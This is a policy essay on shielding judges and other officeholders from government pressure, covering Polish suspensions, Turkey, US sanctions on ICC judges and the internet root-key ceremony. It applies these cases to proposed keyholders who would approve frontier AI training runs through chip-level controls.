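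Solidarity can protect people who don't deserve it. The European Central Bank challenged Latvia's ban on Ilmārs Rimšēvičs in court, and Latvian courts later convicted him of bribery. Politicians from Law and Justice made a similar complaint about judges in general when they called them a caste. Even a Hungarian judge who wanted Varga removed told reporters that staff who can dismiss their own boss will avoid bosses who make them work harder.

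Colleagues can reduce this risk by defending the procedure rather than the person. The 74 judges who supported Iwulski did this when they said that no independent court had examined the request against him. That would have been true whether or not he had done anything wrong in 1982. Iustitia's claim that the charge was a pretext may also have been right, but it depended on the prosecutors' motives, which are much harder to prove.

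The complaint that protesting judges look partisan has some basis too. The Polish judges who answered Puleo and Coman's survey were, on average, well to the left of Law and Justice and much more favourable to the EU. A losing party in a politically sensitive case might reasonably worry about that. But judges have political opinions whether or not they march, and the survey over-represents the most active judges. Staying silent can also look partisan if the government is suspending judges over their rulings.

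Judges on the other side also organize. *Legal mobilisation within the populist Supreme Court in Poland* argues that researchers have paid little attention to the Court's newer members and usually assume they are hostile to the old order because of their ties to Law and Justice. A judges' association would be more credible if it also objected when a minister it likes removes one of those judges without a hearing.

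An association can justify paying an accused member's legal fees and replacing her lost salary more easily than praising her in public, because she needs a lawyer and an income before anyone knows whether she is guilty. It can offer this support to every member on the same terms and end it if a fair court convicts the member. It can then save public protest for cases where the alleged offence is a ruling the member made, or where the accuser has chosen the judges.

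## Foreign courts, governments and publicity

A threatened officeholder can get help from abroad through a binding court order, financial or trade pressure, or publicity. A government may refuse to obey a court order, but financial pressure makes refusal expensive. Publicity hurts a government only as much as it cares about its reputation. Poland faced all three within about three years, so the dates give some idea of what got its suspended judges back to work.

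### European orders and Poland's suspended judges

| Date | Outside measure | What happened to the judges |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2020 | The CJEU orders Poland to suspend the Disciplinary Chamber's work on disciplinary cases | Paweł Juszczyszyn stays suspended. The Chamber keeps ruling on immunity, and suspends Beata Morawiec in October and Igor Tuleya in November |
| 14 July 2021 | The CJEU orders Poland to stop the immunity cases too, and to stop applying parts of the muzzle law | Juszczyszyn and Tuleya stay suspended. A court president bars Maciej Ferek from work in October |
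| 27 October 2021 | The CJEU fines Poland €1 million a day for disobeying the July order | The Chamber suspends Ferek on 16 November, Piotr Gąciarek on 24 November and Maciej Rutkiewicz on 15 December |
| 8 February 2022 | The ECtHR orders that the Chamber must not rule on Włodzimierz Wróbel's immunity | The Chamber cancels its hearing the same day |
| 1 June 2022 | The European Commission approves Poland's recovery plan, with conditions about judges | Juszczyszyn's suspension ended in May. The Chamber's replacement reinstates the other five by March 2023 |
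| December 2022 | The ECtHR orders Poland to suspend the transfer of three Warsaw appeal judges | The government refuses |
| 13 July 2023 | The CJEU rules that Tuleya's suspension broke EU law | The suspension had formally ended in November 2022 |

The CJEU's order of April 2020 covered disciplinary cases, but the Disciplinary Chamber treated requests to lift a judge's immunity as a separate matter. The wording allowed that reading, but the reading defeated the order's purpose because the Chamber could still suspend judges when it ruled on those requests. The CJEU closed this gap fifteen months later.

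Poland openly disobeyed the second order. On the day the CJEU issued it, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that such orders about the courts did not bind the country. Małgorzata Manowska, the Supreme Court's president, kept some cases away from the Chamber, but Ferek's case went ahead. In 2022 a court in Rzeszów held that his suspension had no effect and that he should receive his full salary, but he still could not work. Ferek told ruleoflaw.pl that he needed the new chamber's decision only so that his court would turn on his computer, give him back his office and assign him cases.

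The suspensions also continued after the daily fine began, with the Chamber imposing three more in the next seven weeks. The fine was paid from the state budget, so members of the Chamber could ignore the order without losing their own money. By July 2023 Poland's fines had reached about half a billion euros, according to the Associated Press' *European court says the suspension of a Polish judge criticizing the government*.

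The ECtHR's interim measures for individual judges had a better record. Besides Wróbel's case, ruleoflaw.pl reported in March 2023 that these measures had stalled several other requests to suspend judges. Each order named one judge and only required the authorities to wait. The orders were less useful to judges who had already lost their work. Ferek had none because, according to ruleoflaw.pl, the ECtHR does not grant them to judges whose suspensions are not yet final.

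In December 2022 the ECtHR made a larger request, telling Poland to suspend the transfers of three judges whom the Warsaw appeal court had moved from criminal cases to labour cases. The government refused. Postponing a hearing is presumably easier than reversing a decision that a court president has already carried out, though a handful of cases can't establish that as a rule. The quick result for Wróbel also came at a convenient time, five days after President Andrzej Duda proposed abolishing the Chamber.

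In its ruling on Tuleya, the CJEU answered questions that his own court had sent in late 2020. It said he should be back at work on full pay, but the body that replaced the Chamber had ended his suspension more than seven months earlier. The Associated Press reported that officials were still keeping him from work, although ruleoflaw.pl had listed him as reinstated in March. The ruling came too late to prevent his suspension, but it is likely to be more useful to other judges, because it requires courts to disregard suspensions like his.

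### The recovery money

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had a stronger means of pressure. In the second half of 2021 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, made reinstating suspended judges a condition for paying Poland's share of the EU's pandemic recovery fund. Poland's original plan was worth €23.9 billion in grants and €11.5 billion in loans. At €1 million a day, the fine would have taken about 65 years to equal the grants.

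In the two years after the first CJEU order, no judge whom the Chamber had suspended over a ruling returned to work. Then Juszczyszyn's suspension ended nine days before the Commission approved the plan, parliament abolished the Chamber in July, and the other five judges were free to return within another nine months. The timing suggests the money mattered more than the orders. But the fine was growing, and the government had other reasons to want less conflict with the EU after Russia invaded Ukraine. The orders also gave the Commission a legal reason for its condition.

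The Commission asked for less than it had first demanded. The plan it approved gave suspended judges a right to a review of their cases, with a first hearing within three months and a decision within twelve. Four European associations of judges sued, arguing that the CJEU's judgments required immediate reinstatement. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in 2024 because the associations had no standing to bring it. The associations' objection mattered in practice because a judge could remain suspended during the review, and the reviewing panel might include someone appointed through the remade judicial council, as Ferek's panel did.

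A government can also meet a condition about suspended judges more easily than one about the rules, since six reinstatements are easy to count. The site ruleoflaw.pl pointed out that Ferek's return let the government say it had met one of the conditions, although other motions to suspend judges were still pending. The Commission made the first regular payment, €6.3 billion, in April 2024, after Donald Tusk had taken office. Parliament had not repealed the muzzle law, so the money helped the best-known judges more than it protected judges who might be targeted later.

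### Murat Arslan

On 9 October 2017, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) gave the Václav Havel Human Rights Prize, worth €60,000, to Murat Arslan, who had been in prison in Turkey for almost a year. Arslan was the president of YARSAV, a Turkish judges' association that had been closed down. PACE's *Václav Havel Human Rights Prize 2017 awarded to Murat Arslan* (2017) called him a staunch supporter of judicial independence. In a message read at the Council of Europe, Arslan said that Turkey was declaring defenders of the law to be terrorists.

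The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs responded the same day with its *Press Release Regarding Awarding of the 2017 Vaclav Havel Human Rights Prize* (2017), which objected that a terrorism suspect's case was still before the courts and that the prize could only help supporters of terrorism. The first point was fair, because a prize jury can't test criminal evidence. But the press release also called Arslan a member of Fethullah Gülen's movement, fifteen months before any court convicted him.

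Turkey also gave up its place among the Council of Europe's six largest contributors. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey no longer major Council of Europe donor* reported that its contribution had risen from €14 million in 2015 to €34 million in 2016, which also brought it more seats in the assembly. Returning to the old level would have cost the Council about €20 million a year, and the assembly had little to withhold from Turkey in return. Cyprus Mail's *Turkey to cut European rights funding to protest award for jailed judge* reported that Foreign Minister Mevlüt Çavuşoğlu called the award "the last straw" and said Turkey would accept any consequences.

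On 18 January 2019 an Ankara court sentenced Arslan to ten years for membership in an armed terrorist organization. His lawyers had asked the judges to withdraw, arguing that the judges were no longer independent, but the court refused, according to Bianet's *Former YARSAV Chair Murat Arslan Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*. PACE's rapporteur on human rights defenders said he was "very concerned" and cited serious allegations that the authorities had violated Turkish law.

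Arslan had served three quarters of his sentence by April 2024, and the authorities acknowledged his good behaviour. According to MEDEL, a European federation of judges' and prosecutors' associations, they still refused him parole twice, partly because he had supposedly made too little effort to reintegrate into society. *What does the State want from Murat Arslan?* (Kurşun, 2025) recounts that by December 2025 his 20-year-old son was in intensive care in San Francisco after a motorcycle accident. Arslan remained in prison until 17 October 2026, when he was released after 3,651 days, having served his whole sentence, as MEDEL's *Murat ARSLAN, magistrat turc, est libre* (2026) reports.

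The prize clearly did not shorten Arslan's time in prison. It may have made the authorities less willing to grant him parole, but this is harder to judge because nobody can observe how they would have treated him if he had been less famous.

US pressure worked much faster for Andrew Brunson, an American pastor whom Turkey jailed in the same month as Arslan, also partly over alleged links to Gülen's movement. In August 2018 the US sanctioned two Turkish ministers and doubled its tariffs on Turkish steel and aluminium, and the lira fell sharply. That October a Turkish court convicted Brunson but let him leave the country. The US was willing to damage its relations with an ally over one of its own citizens, but no foreign government had a comparable reason to do that for a Turkish judge.

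A binding order without leverage can fail too, as it did for the UN judge Aydın Sefa Akay.

### The #FreeThe20 campaign

Individual stories are a poor guide to how well publicity works, because campaigners may pick prisoners who were likely to go free anyway, or the most hopeless cases. Myrick and Weinstein, in *Making Sense of Human Rights Diplomacy*, tried to avoid this problem by studying #FreeThe20, a campaign the US government began in September 2015 to publicly call for the release of twenty female political prisoners.

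They compared the women's release rates with those of two other groups. The first was women whom the State Department had considered for the campaign but left out. These women had passed at least some of the same selection, though officials may have dropped cases where they expected publicity to do harm. The second was women imprisoned at the same time in the countries the campaign targeted. This comparison helps to rule out a general amnesty as the explanation, but the featured women may have been better known to begin with. The two comparisons have different weaknesses, and both suggested that the campaign was highly effective.

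Myrick and Weinstein argue that the campaign succeeded because it led a powerful government, the United States, to use its leverage. In their account, US officials who wanted to help a prisoner normally had to compete with colleagues who had other business with the same country. Naming a woman in public broke this deadlock and let them push for private talks and offer specific inducements for her release. Interviews with US officials and an analysis of media coverage turned up little evidence that the campaign worked in the ways usually expected, by damaging a government's reputation or bringing in other foreign supporters.

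With only twenty women, the size of the effect is uncertain. If twelve of them had been released, a 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying release rate would run from about 39 to 78 percent. One campaign by the US government is also weak evidence of what a petition from a foreign bar association would achieve. Besides release from prison, a suspended judge needs her post back, which a foreign government may care about less.

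Research on China suggests that the effect of international publicity on political prisoners depends on its timing. The political scientist Jamie Gruffydd-Jones used a database of Chinese political prisoners from 1994 to 2017 and recorded whether human rights groups, major international media or the State Department had highlighted each case (The World, 2022). Publicity before sentencing made early release about 70 percent more likely, but publicity afterwards had no effect and may even have been counterproductive. A government can drop an unfinished case fairly quietly, whereas freeing a convicted prisoner looks more like giving in.

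Arslan received his prize before he was sentenced, so by this standard it was well timed, but it still failed. The 70 percent increase was found in China and may not apply to Turkey, and a small chance raised by 70 percent is still small. Two of China's most famous prisoners fit the argument about leverage better. Wei Jingsheng was freed in 1993 while Beijing was bidding for the 2000 Olympics, but the authorities detained him again the next year, after the bid had failed. Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison and died in custody.

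### Foreign support as evidence of disloyalty

Outside support also gives a government something new to use against an officeholder. Hungary's pro-government press cited two judges' meeting with the US ambassador as proof that they served a foreign power. In Turkey, Arslan's prize let the government present the Council of Europe as a supporter of terrorists. In both cases the accusers treated the contact itself as the offence, so they needed no evidence that anyone had decided a case differently.

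A judge can answer this accusation better if she has turned to a court her country agreed to obey than if she has visited an embassy. Going to such a court is not a complete defence, since Tuleya's question to the CJEU led to a disciplinary inquiry. But the order that helped Wróbel came through a procedure Poland had accepted by treaty, and he did not need a foreign government's goodwill to get it.

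### US sanctions on International Criminal Court judges

Foreign governments can also apply the pressure. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The US is not one of its 125 member states. In February 2025 President Donald Trump authorized sanctions on people involved in the ICC's work against the US and its allies. The US sanctioned the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, first and judges later that year. According to *World court judges sue Trump administration over sanctions* (Psaledakis, 2026), the US was retaliating for an arrest warrant against the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and an earlier decision to open a case on alleged war crimes by American troops in Afghanistan.

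In December 2025 the US sanctioned two ICC appeal judges, Gocha Lordkipanidze of Georgia and Erdenebalsuren Damdin of Mongolia, who had just rejected an Israeli challenge. The stated ground was "illegitimate targeting of Israel," according to JURIST's *US imposes sanctions on two ICC judges who rejected Israeli challenge* (2025). The International Bar Association (IBA) counted eight sanctioned judges after that. In August 2026 the US added the ICC's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, bringing the number to nine of the court's 18 judges, according to Corder's *ICC slams US decision to sanction court's president, prosecution lawyer* (2026).

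The sanctions formally freeze a judge's assets in the US and bar the judge and their family from entering the country, but their effects extend much further. Anyone who gives a sanctioned person "financial, material, or technological support" risks heavy US fines and prison, Newsday explains, and most international banks need access to dollars. Some sanctioned people therefore lost accounts at banks outside the US, and some of their children lost American visas, according to Courthouse News. An insurer may also cancel the policy on a judge's house. The UN rapporteur Margaret Satterthwaite says in *Life under sanctions* that many people would call this over-enforcement, because frightened companies cut off more than they have to.

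Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards, which made it hard to book a hotel or pay for groceries. Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her, and an e-book she had bought disappeared from her device. None of this required a conviction, and immunity from arrest does not stop a bank from closing a judge's account.

The US objects that the ICC claims power over citizens of countries that never joined it. Marc Weller sets out the dispute in EJIL:Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026). Under a long-standing principle of international law, no state has to answer to an international tribunal without its consent, and the US extends this principle to its soldiers and officials. The ICC's statute, however, covers crimes anyone commits on a member's territory. Weller calls one of the ICC's arguments, which compares its founding to the UN's, "somewhat daring." But he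 points out that any state may already try foreigners for grave war crimes, so states should be able to pool that power in a common court.

The American objection is a serious legal argument that other governments share, but it does not justify freezing a judge's bank account because she found the other side's argument more convincing. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's stated aims also go beyond a change in jurisdiction. AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026) reports that he said the US would dismantle the ICC "piece by piece" until it no longer threatened Americans.

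The ICC called the August sanctions a "flagrant attack" on its independence and said it would continue its work. In June 2026 Prost, Solomy Balungi Bossa of Uganda and Reine Alapini-Gansou of Benin sued Trump and his administration in New York, arguing that the sanctions were meant to punish and coerce them. Human Rights Watch and three other groups filed their own suit in August. The judges' case was still pending when the US announced sanctions on the ICC itself on 9 October, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

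There is some evidence that judges have resisted pressure from sanctions. Lordkipanidze and Damdin ruled against Israel when, by the IBA's count, six of their colleagues were already under sanctions. But one ruling is weak evidence of how other judges will decide, and if a prosecutor avoids a case because of the sanctions, there is no judgment to examine.

The pressure may have more effect on the ICC's member governments. Venezuela and Chad announced in the summer of 2026 that they planned to leave, which brought the number of departing countries to five in a year. The sanctions on the whole institution take effect on 7 April 2027 and will punish companies and individuals who provide it with services. Member states planned to discuss how to delay or soften the sanctions at their annual meeting, which began on 30 November. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (Van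 den Berg, 2026) reported that the members were unlikely to agree on reforms, but several diplomats said in private that the ICC's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states could be "clarified." If the clarification narrowed that power, the US would get part of what it wants without any judge changing a vote.

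## Protecting the people who hold keys to AI compute

The sanctioned ICC judges took office under rules written without closed bank accounts in mind. AI keyholders do not exist yet, so designers can still decide who holds a key, who can dismiss a keyholder and what happens if the police arrest one. Most published proposals leave these questions open.

### What keyholders would approve

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an early version of the idea, in which engineers would modify AI chips so that a large job starts only when every required party has signed it. The signers could be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The paper calls this speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. It warns that a veto gives each signer great power to block useful work, and that signers must know a good deal about a job to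 judge it, although some details are trade secrets.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) places this kind of control in the third phase of a four-phase agreement among the states that control the supply of advanced chips. Every party would have to approve a frontier training run, which Belfield compares to distributing a veto. Smuggled chips would also be worth less, because they would not work without the signatures.

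Other designs require people to keep signing licences for the chips to keep working. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits into each chip. A signed licence gives each circuit an allowance, which shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work. Petrie suggests that several independent parties share control of the signing keys. If they sign no new licences, the chips eventually stop working, and they stop permanently if every copy of the keys has been destroyed.

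Signers could also approve general rules instead of individual runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs. A group of states could update the rules by signing new software.

A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes a simple version. Every approver must sign each new set of rules, which expires after perhaps three months. If they cannot agree on the next set, the chips lock unless a majority extends the old one, so a single approver cannot lock them by refusing to sign. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes accepting approval from any k of n parties, and notes that an update could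 change how the chips accept later updates.

In most of these schemes, the signers are states or institutions. *Governable AI* (2025) comes closest to having named keyholders. Each authorized person plugs a personal hardware key into a terminal to sign the rules, and the device loads the rules only if M of the N people have signed.

### What exists, and what the designers say about pressure

Nobody has built such a system for training runs. Cryptocurrency owners already use shared signatures to protect funds, but it is harder to make chips that enforce a signature requirement even when their owner has physical access to them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop controls built into the chip, and that sufficiently wide deployment would take another four years. If the firms started now, the controls would be in wide enough use by mid-2032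 at the earliest.

Four of the eight proposals for international AI agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) include approval by an authority before training. The paper assesses only whether the technical measures could work, not the institutions. Petrie likewise treats how signers reach their decisions as out of scope.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* says that signers should have incentives to assess risk accurately, but its discussion of shared control does not cover threats against signers. Ansari lists two open questions: who selects the signatories, and what happens when one does not respond. The second question also applies to keyholders held in police custody, who would be unable to respond.

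*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recognizes the problem most directly. It notes in a footnote that a state could divide its votes among several independent representatives, but would probably have an incentive to force them to vote as a bloc.

This gap is understandable, because a state that signs through an official wants the official to obey. Independence matters only if the keyholder is supposed to decide for herself. If she is, the engineering addresses only part of the problem. An attacker would have to get past most of the thousands of circuits on one of Petrie's chips to unlock it, but a government that can frighten enough keyholders doesn't need to break the chip's security.

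### The people who hold the internet's root key

The closest working precedent comes from the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let a computer check that an address is genuine, and the chain of signatures ends at a single root key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which is part of the non-profit ICANN, keeps this key in two secure facilities in the United States.

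IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the outsiders who take part. Fourteen are cryptographic officers, seven for each facility, and at least three of the seven normally have to attend when IANA uses the key. The officers hold physical keys to deposit boxes containing the cards that activate the equipment. Another seven people hold shares of the credentials needed to restore a backup. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires five of those seven for a restoration. There are also twelve reserves.

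The 21 people in the main posts are listed under 17 countries, including China, Zimbabwe and Chile, and only three are American. Four have served since 2010.

The names of the Trusted Community Representatives are public, along with their countries and years of service. IANA's *Call for volunteers as Trusted Community Representatives* explains that people should trust the system more readily if recognized figures take part and report back. Anonymous representatives could not provide that reassurance, because nobody could check that they were outsiders. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* excludes anyone from ICANN, its affiliate PTI or Verisign, which maintains the root zone. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Information*, the public can see scripts, logs and photographs of the key ceremonies, as well as independent audits. Kim Davies, who heads IANA's services, says recordings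 are also archived.

The representatives are unpaid, but ICANN covers their travel and gives them a stipend for incidental costs, though it did not always do so. In a 2014 discussion on a technical mailing list, *the seven people who hold the keys to worldwide internet security*, Joe described both sides of an argument about this. Some people thought it was a strength that ICANN paid nothing, because nobody could accuse it of buying support. Others called this nonsense, since the representatives' job was to criticize what they saw, whoever paid their expenses.

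The emergency rules show how little power the officers have. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), if the officers cannot attend, staff reschedule the ceremony. If there is no time for that, staff may drill open the deposit boxes on camera. If they cannot reach either facility, they may create a temporary key elsewhere. The pandemic made such disruption a real concern in 2020, when Domain Incite reported that, in the worst case, parts of the internet could come to a halt that July. IANA then added a procedure for producing signatures further in advance.

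That is a sensible priority for a service that billions of people use. But it makes the officers more like witnesses than people with a veto, so a government would gain little by arresting one. The precedent shows that volunteers in many countries can look after credentials reliably for sixteen years, but it is weak evidence of how they would behave under pressure, because they rarely have anything controversial to decide. An AI scheme could not safely copy the emergency rule, since whoever declared the emergency could go ahead without the keyholders.

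### How keyholders differ from judges

Igor Tuleya waited two years to return to the bench, but he could then decide cases as before. A keyholder's forced signature can do lasting harm much sooner. If she signs under threat and the training run finishes, a court can punish whoever threatened her, but the model will still exist, possibly in several copies. A forced refusal is usually easier to undo, because the developer can start the run later. It could do more harm if keyholders also renew licences for chips already in use, because refusing could shut down services that people depend on.

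A government might demand that keyholders approve a military model or refuse a company that supports the opposition. Raising the number of required signatures makes an approval harder to obtain and a refusal easier, as the earlier 5-of-9 calculation showed.

Keyholders would also have far fewer colleagues than judges do. Iustitia's 3,500 members could replace the lost pay of six suspended judges at very little cost to each member. If a government cut off the pay of three keyholders out of nine, the other six would have to give up a third of their own pay to make everyone equal. Keyholders also have no professional association to support them and no shared tradition of what a keyholder should refuse to do.

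A keyholder who only says yes or no also gives supporters much less to defend than a judge who publishes reasons. Requiring the keyholders to publish a short joint explanation of each decision, leaving out trade secrets, would probably help.

### Two disputes at OpenAI

Neither of these disputes involved cryptographic keys or a government, but both show how pressure can work inside an AI company.

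On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. Investors pressed for his return, and Microsoft, the largest of them, offered to hire him and his colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. One of the four directors, Ilya Sutskever, also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Within five days Altman had an agreement to return, and three of the four directors were leaving the board.

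Helen Toner, one of the three, later said Altman had withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it. Many employees thought the directors had put the company at risk without a good explanation. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board and, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety.

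Employees are entitled to resign and investors to complain, so this pressure was mostly legitimate. It still took less than a week to defeat directors who had clear formal authority. The staff could take their work elsewhere, and the directors had given the public little reason to side with them. This suggests that keyholders would be in a similarly weak position if a developer could move a run to chips the keyholders did not control.

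The Associated Press reported the second dispute, from October 2026, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. All three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

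A company has good reasons to protect confidential information, and it is not clear from these public accounts who is right. But OpenAI did not have to convince anyone outside the company before it dismissed them. A keyholder who worked for the company whose runs she approved could be dismissed in the same way. The root-key scheme avoids this by excluding employees of the organizations involved. An AI keyholder would also need written permission to discuss a run with named outside experts, so that nobody could later treat an ordinary conversation as misconduct.

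### Keyholders in several countries

Nobody has tested any protection for AI keyholders, so the assessments below are inferences from what happened to judges, central bankers and other officials.

Suppose that five of nine keyholders must sign and that no more than two live in any one country. A government that arrests both keyholders in its country may still need to influence three people abroad, whether it wants to force an approval or a refusal. Aydın Sefa Akay's case supports spreading keyholders across countries, because the Turkish police could not have detained his UN colleagues elsewhere.

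Living abroad does not fully protect keyholders, as the US sanctions on ICC judges showed. The government of the country where the chips are located also controls the building that houses them. Foreign keyholders can refuse to give that government signatures, but whether this stops the chips from running depends on how hard the locks are to bypass.

The main drawback is political. A government may refuse to let foreigners block its use of its own data centres, and its newspapers could call the keyholders foreign agents, as Hungary's did with two judges who had met the American ambassador. Voters in one country cannot easily hold a keyholder in another to account. Nine people in different time zones will also take longer to consult an expert or discuss a doubtful request, though this hardly matters for a run that takes months.

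Spreading the keyholders across countries is still probably the most valuable of these protections, as long as governments don't choose their own keyholders. If they do, the nine keyholders may end up voting in five or six blocs, each representing a government.

### Secret names

Colombia and Peru tried to protect judges by hiding their identities. Colombia introduced anonymous judges for drug and terrorism cases in 1991, after traffickers had murdered many judges. Peru followed in 1992, during President Alberto Fujimori's campaign against the Shining Path guerrillas. It used anonymous judges in civilian terrorism trials and military treason trials. The judges sat behind one-way glass, and equipment distorted their voices. Peru ended the practice in 1997 and Colombia in 1999.

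The Inter-American Court of Human Rights examined the Peruvian system in *Castillo Petruzzi et al. v. Peru* (1999), a case about four Chileans whom anonymous military judges had convicted of treason. The court found that defendants who do not know who is judging them cannot tell whether the judge is competent or has a conflict of interest, and it ordered a new trial. By then Peru had begun pardoning people wrongly imprisoned for terrorism, and it eventually pardoned several hundred. The same laws also prevented defence lawyers from questioning the police officers who had investigated their clients, so anonymity was not the only cause of the wrongful convictions.

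Secrecy did not always keep the judges safe either. In September 1992 gunmen in Medellín killed Myriam Rocío Vélez, an anonymous judge who had worked on a murder case against the trafficker Pablo Escobar.

Colombia and Peru hid judges' identities from traffickers and guerrillas, but the state that appointed and paid the judges knew who they were. Secret names would therefore give keyholders little protection from the government most likely to pressure them, if that government had any part in appointing them. Secrecy would also stop journalists from checking keyholders for conflicts of interest, and colleagues from noticing that one of them had disappeared.

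It seems better to publish keyholders' names, as IANA does, and keep their home addresses and details about their relatives private. Even this limited secrecy may fail, as the Hungarian app leak shows.

### Secret votes

Keyholders whose identities are public can still vote in secret, using joint signatures that do not show who signed. This would defeat the cheap bribe in Dal Bó's model and make it harder to single out a keyholder who refused.

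Ordinary signatures protect a keyholder less against pressure to approve a run than against pressure to refuse one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that anyone can prove a signature exists by showing it, whereas proving that someone did not sign would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key. A keyholder can therefore easily prove to a government that she approved a run, but a government that wanted her to refuse would have more trouble confirming that she had obeyed.

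The scheme should publish the outcome but not the count, since a unanimous count would reveal every vote. A government can still threaten all nine keyholders over the result.

Secret votes make keyholders considerably less accountable. If a developer bribes two keyholders, nobody will see their names on a suspicious approval. An outside panel could keep a sealed record of the votes and open it only when there is independent evidence of bribery. That would help investigators, but it would also create a list that a government might obtain. Secret votes look worthwhile if the keyholders come from several countries and publish joint reasons. Secrecy adds much less protection if one government has power over all of them.

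### Waiting periods

A waiting period between the last signature and the start of a run would give a keyholder time to withdraw her approval, and a court time to look into a complaint that someone had threatened her.

Earlier cases suggest roughly how long this should be. Lisa Cook had a court order protecting her job fifteen days after President Trump's letter dismissing her. OpenAI's directors lost their dispute in five days, and the Turkish judges Metin Özçelik and Mustafa Başer were each in prison six days after ruling. Three weeks would have been long enough for Cook to get her order, but it would not have helped the Turkish judges, because no domestic court was willing to protect them.

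Three weeks is a short delay for a planned training run. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the most capable systems take months to train and that only a few companies attempt such runs, once or twice a year. The pace may have quickened since then, but a developer can ask for approval while it is still preparing the run. A delay would be much more harmful if keyholders also had to approve urgent security fixes, so those need a faster route with narrow limits on what the new software may change.

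Stopping a training run should not require a waiting period, because a few lost days can usually be made up. This makes obstruction easier, so a stop order should lapse after a week or two unless enough keyholders renew it.

A waiting period is the easiest of these protections to adopt, but it works only if the keyholder is free to speak and an honest court or panel can hear her.

### Pay, legal defence and removal

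A keyholder may give in well before a trial if she expects to lose half her salary, as Beata Morawiec did, or to face almost twelve years of legal trouble, as Andreas Georgiou did.

A fund could continue her salary and pay her lawyers until a fair court reaches a final verdict. If nine keyholders each earned $200,000 a year, paying them all for twelve years would cost $21.6 million, plus legal fees. Belfield put the cost of a single frontier training run in 2024 at $10 million to $100 million, so the industry could afford this. Neither the developers nor any single government should control the fund, and it should keep its money in more than one country.

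The fund would sometimes pay for the defence of someone who had taken a bribe. It could seek repayment after a conviction, but would probably not recover much. A guaranteed income would not protect keyholders from violence, which can replace bribery when officials are better paid, so they would also need physical security.

Removal is harder to get right. Cook's case shows the danger of letting the person who wants an officeholder removed choose the panel. An outside panel for keyholders could consist of retired judges from several countries, appointed by different bodies before any dispute begins. It would follow the procedural standards for fair removal discussed earlier and would need a way to examine secret evidence.

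Protection of this kind can leave a guilty person in office, as it may have done with Ilmārs Rimšēvičs at Latvia's central bank. A similar mistake would matter less with keyholders, because one corrupt person out of nine cannot approve a run alone. Slow dismissals are therefore less risky under this scheme than in a court with a single judge.

Changing the list of keyholders should also require the panel's consent, along with more signatures and a longer wait than a training run does. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* allows an update to change how later updates are approved. If the five signatures that approve a training run were enough for such a change, five frightened keyholders could approve one run and then hand over control of every future decision.

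### Recording pressure

A keyholder could have a duty to record every attempt to influence a pending decision, including friendly phone calls from ministers and job offers. She would send each entry to the panel the same day, and the panel would publish it, perhaps after removing details about her family.

Dated records have helped expose campaigns against judges in Hungary and Poland. If a court later has to judge a government's motives, a record made before an arrest would be much better evidence than a recollection from afterwards.

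A public log is less certain to deter anyone. A prime minister who announces on television that officials must resign is not worried about publicity. The log would probably work better against private attempts to influence officeholders, such as the informal conversations about pending cases that researchers found in Russia and Ukraine.

The log could also do some damage. A keyholder might make a false entry to embarrass an opponent, and experts might stop giving her candid advice if every conversation became public. If she reported a threat against her children, publishing it immediately could put them in more danger. The panel should be able to delay publishing an entry, and should let the people named in it reply. Routine technical advice could be logged as a short summary.

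### When a keyholder is detained

A scheme needs a rule, set in advance, for how an arrest affects the count. Suppose a run requires signatures from five of nine keyholders, and four support it while five oppose it, so it is not approved. A government that wants the run then detains three of the opponents.

| Rule after the arrests | Signatures needed | What happens to the run |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of the six who are free decides | 4 | It goes ahead with the four supporters |
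| The number stays at five | 5 | It still fails |
| Three reserves step in at once | 5 | It goes ahead if any one reserve supports it |
| All new runs stop until the three are free | None possible | It cannot start |

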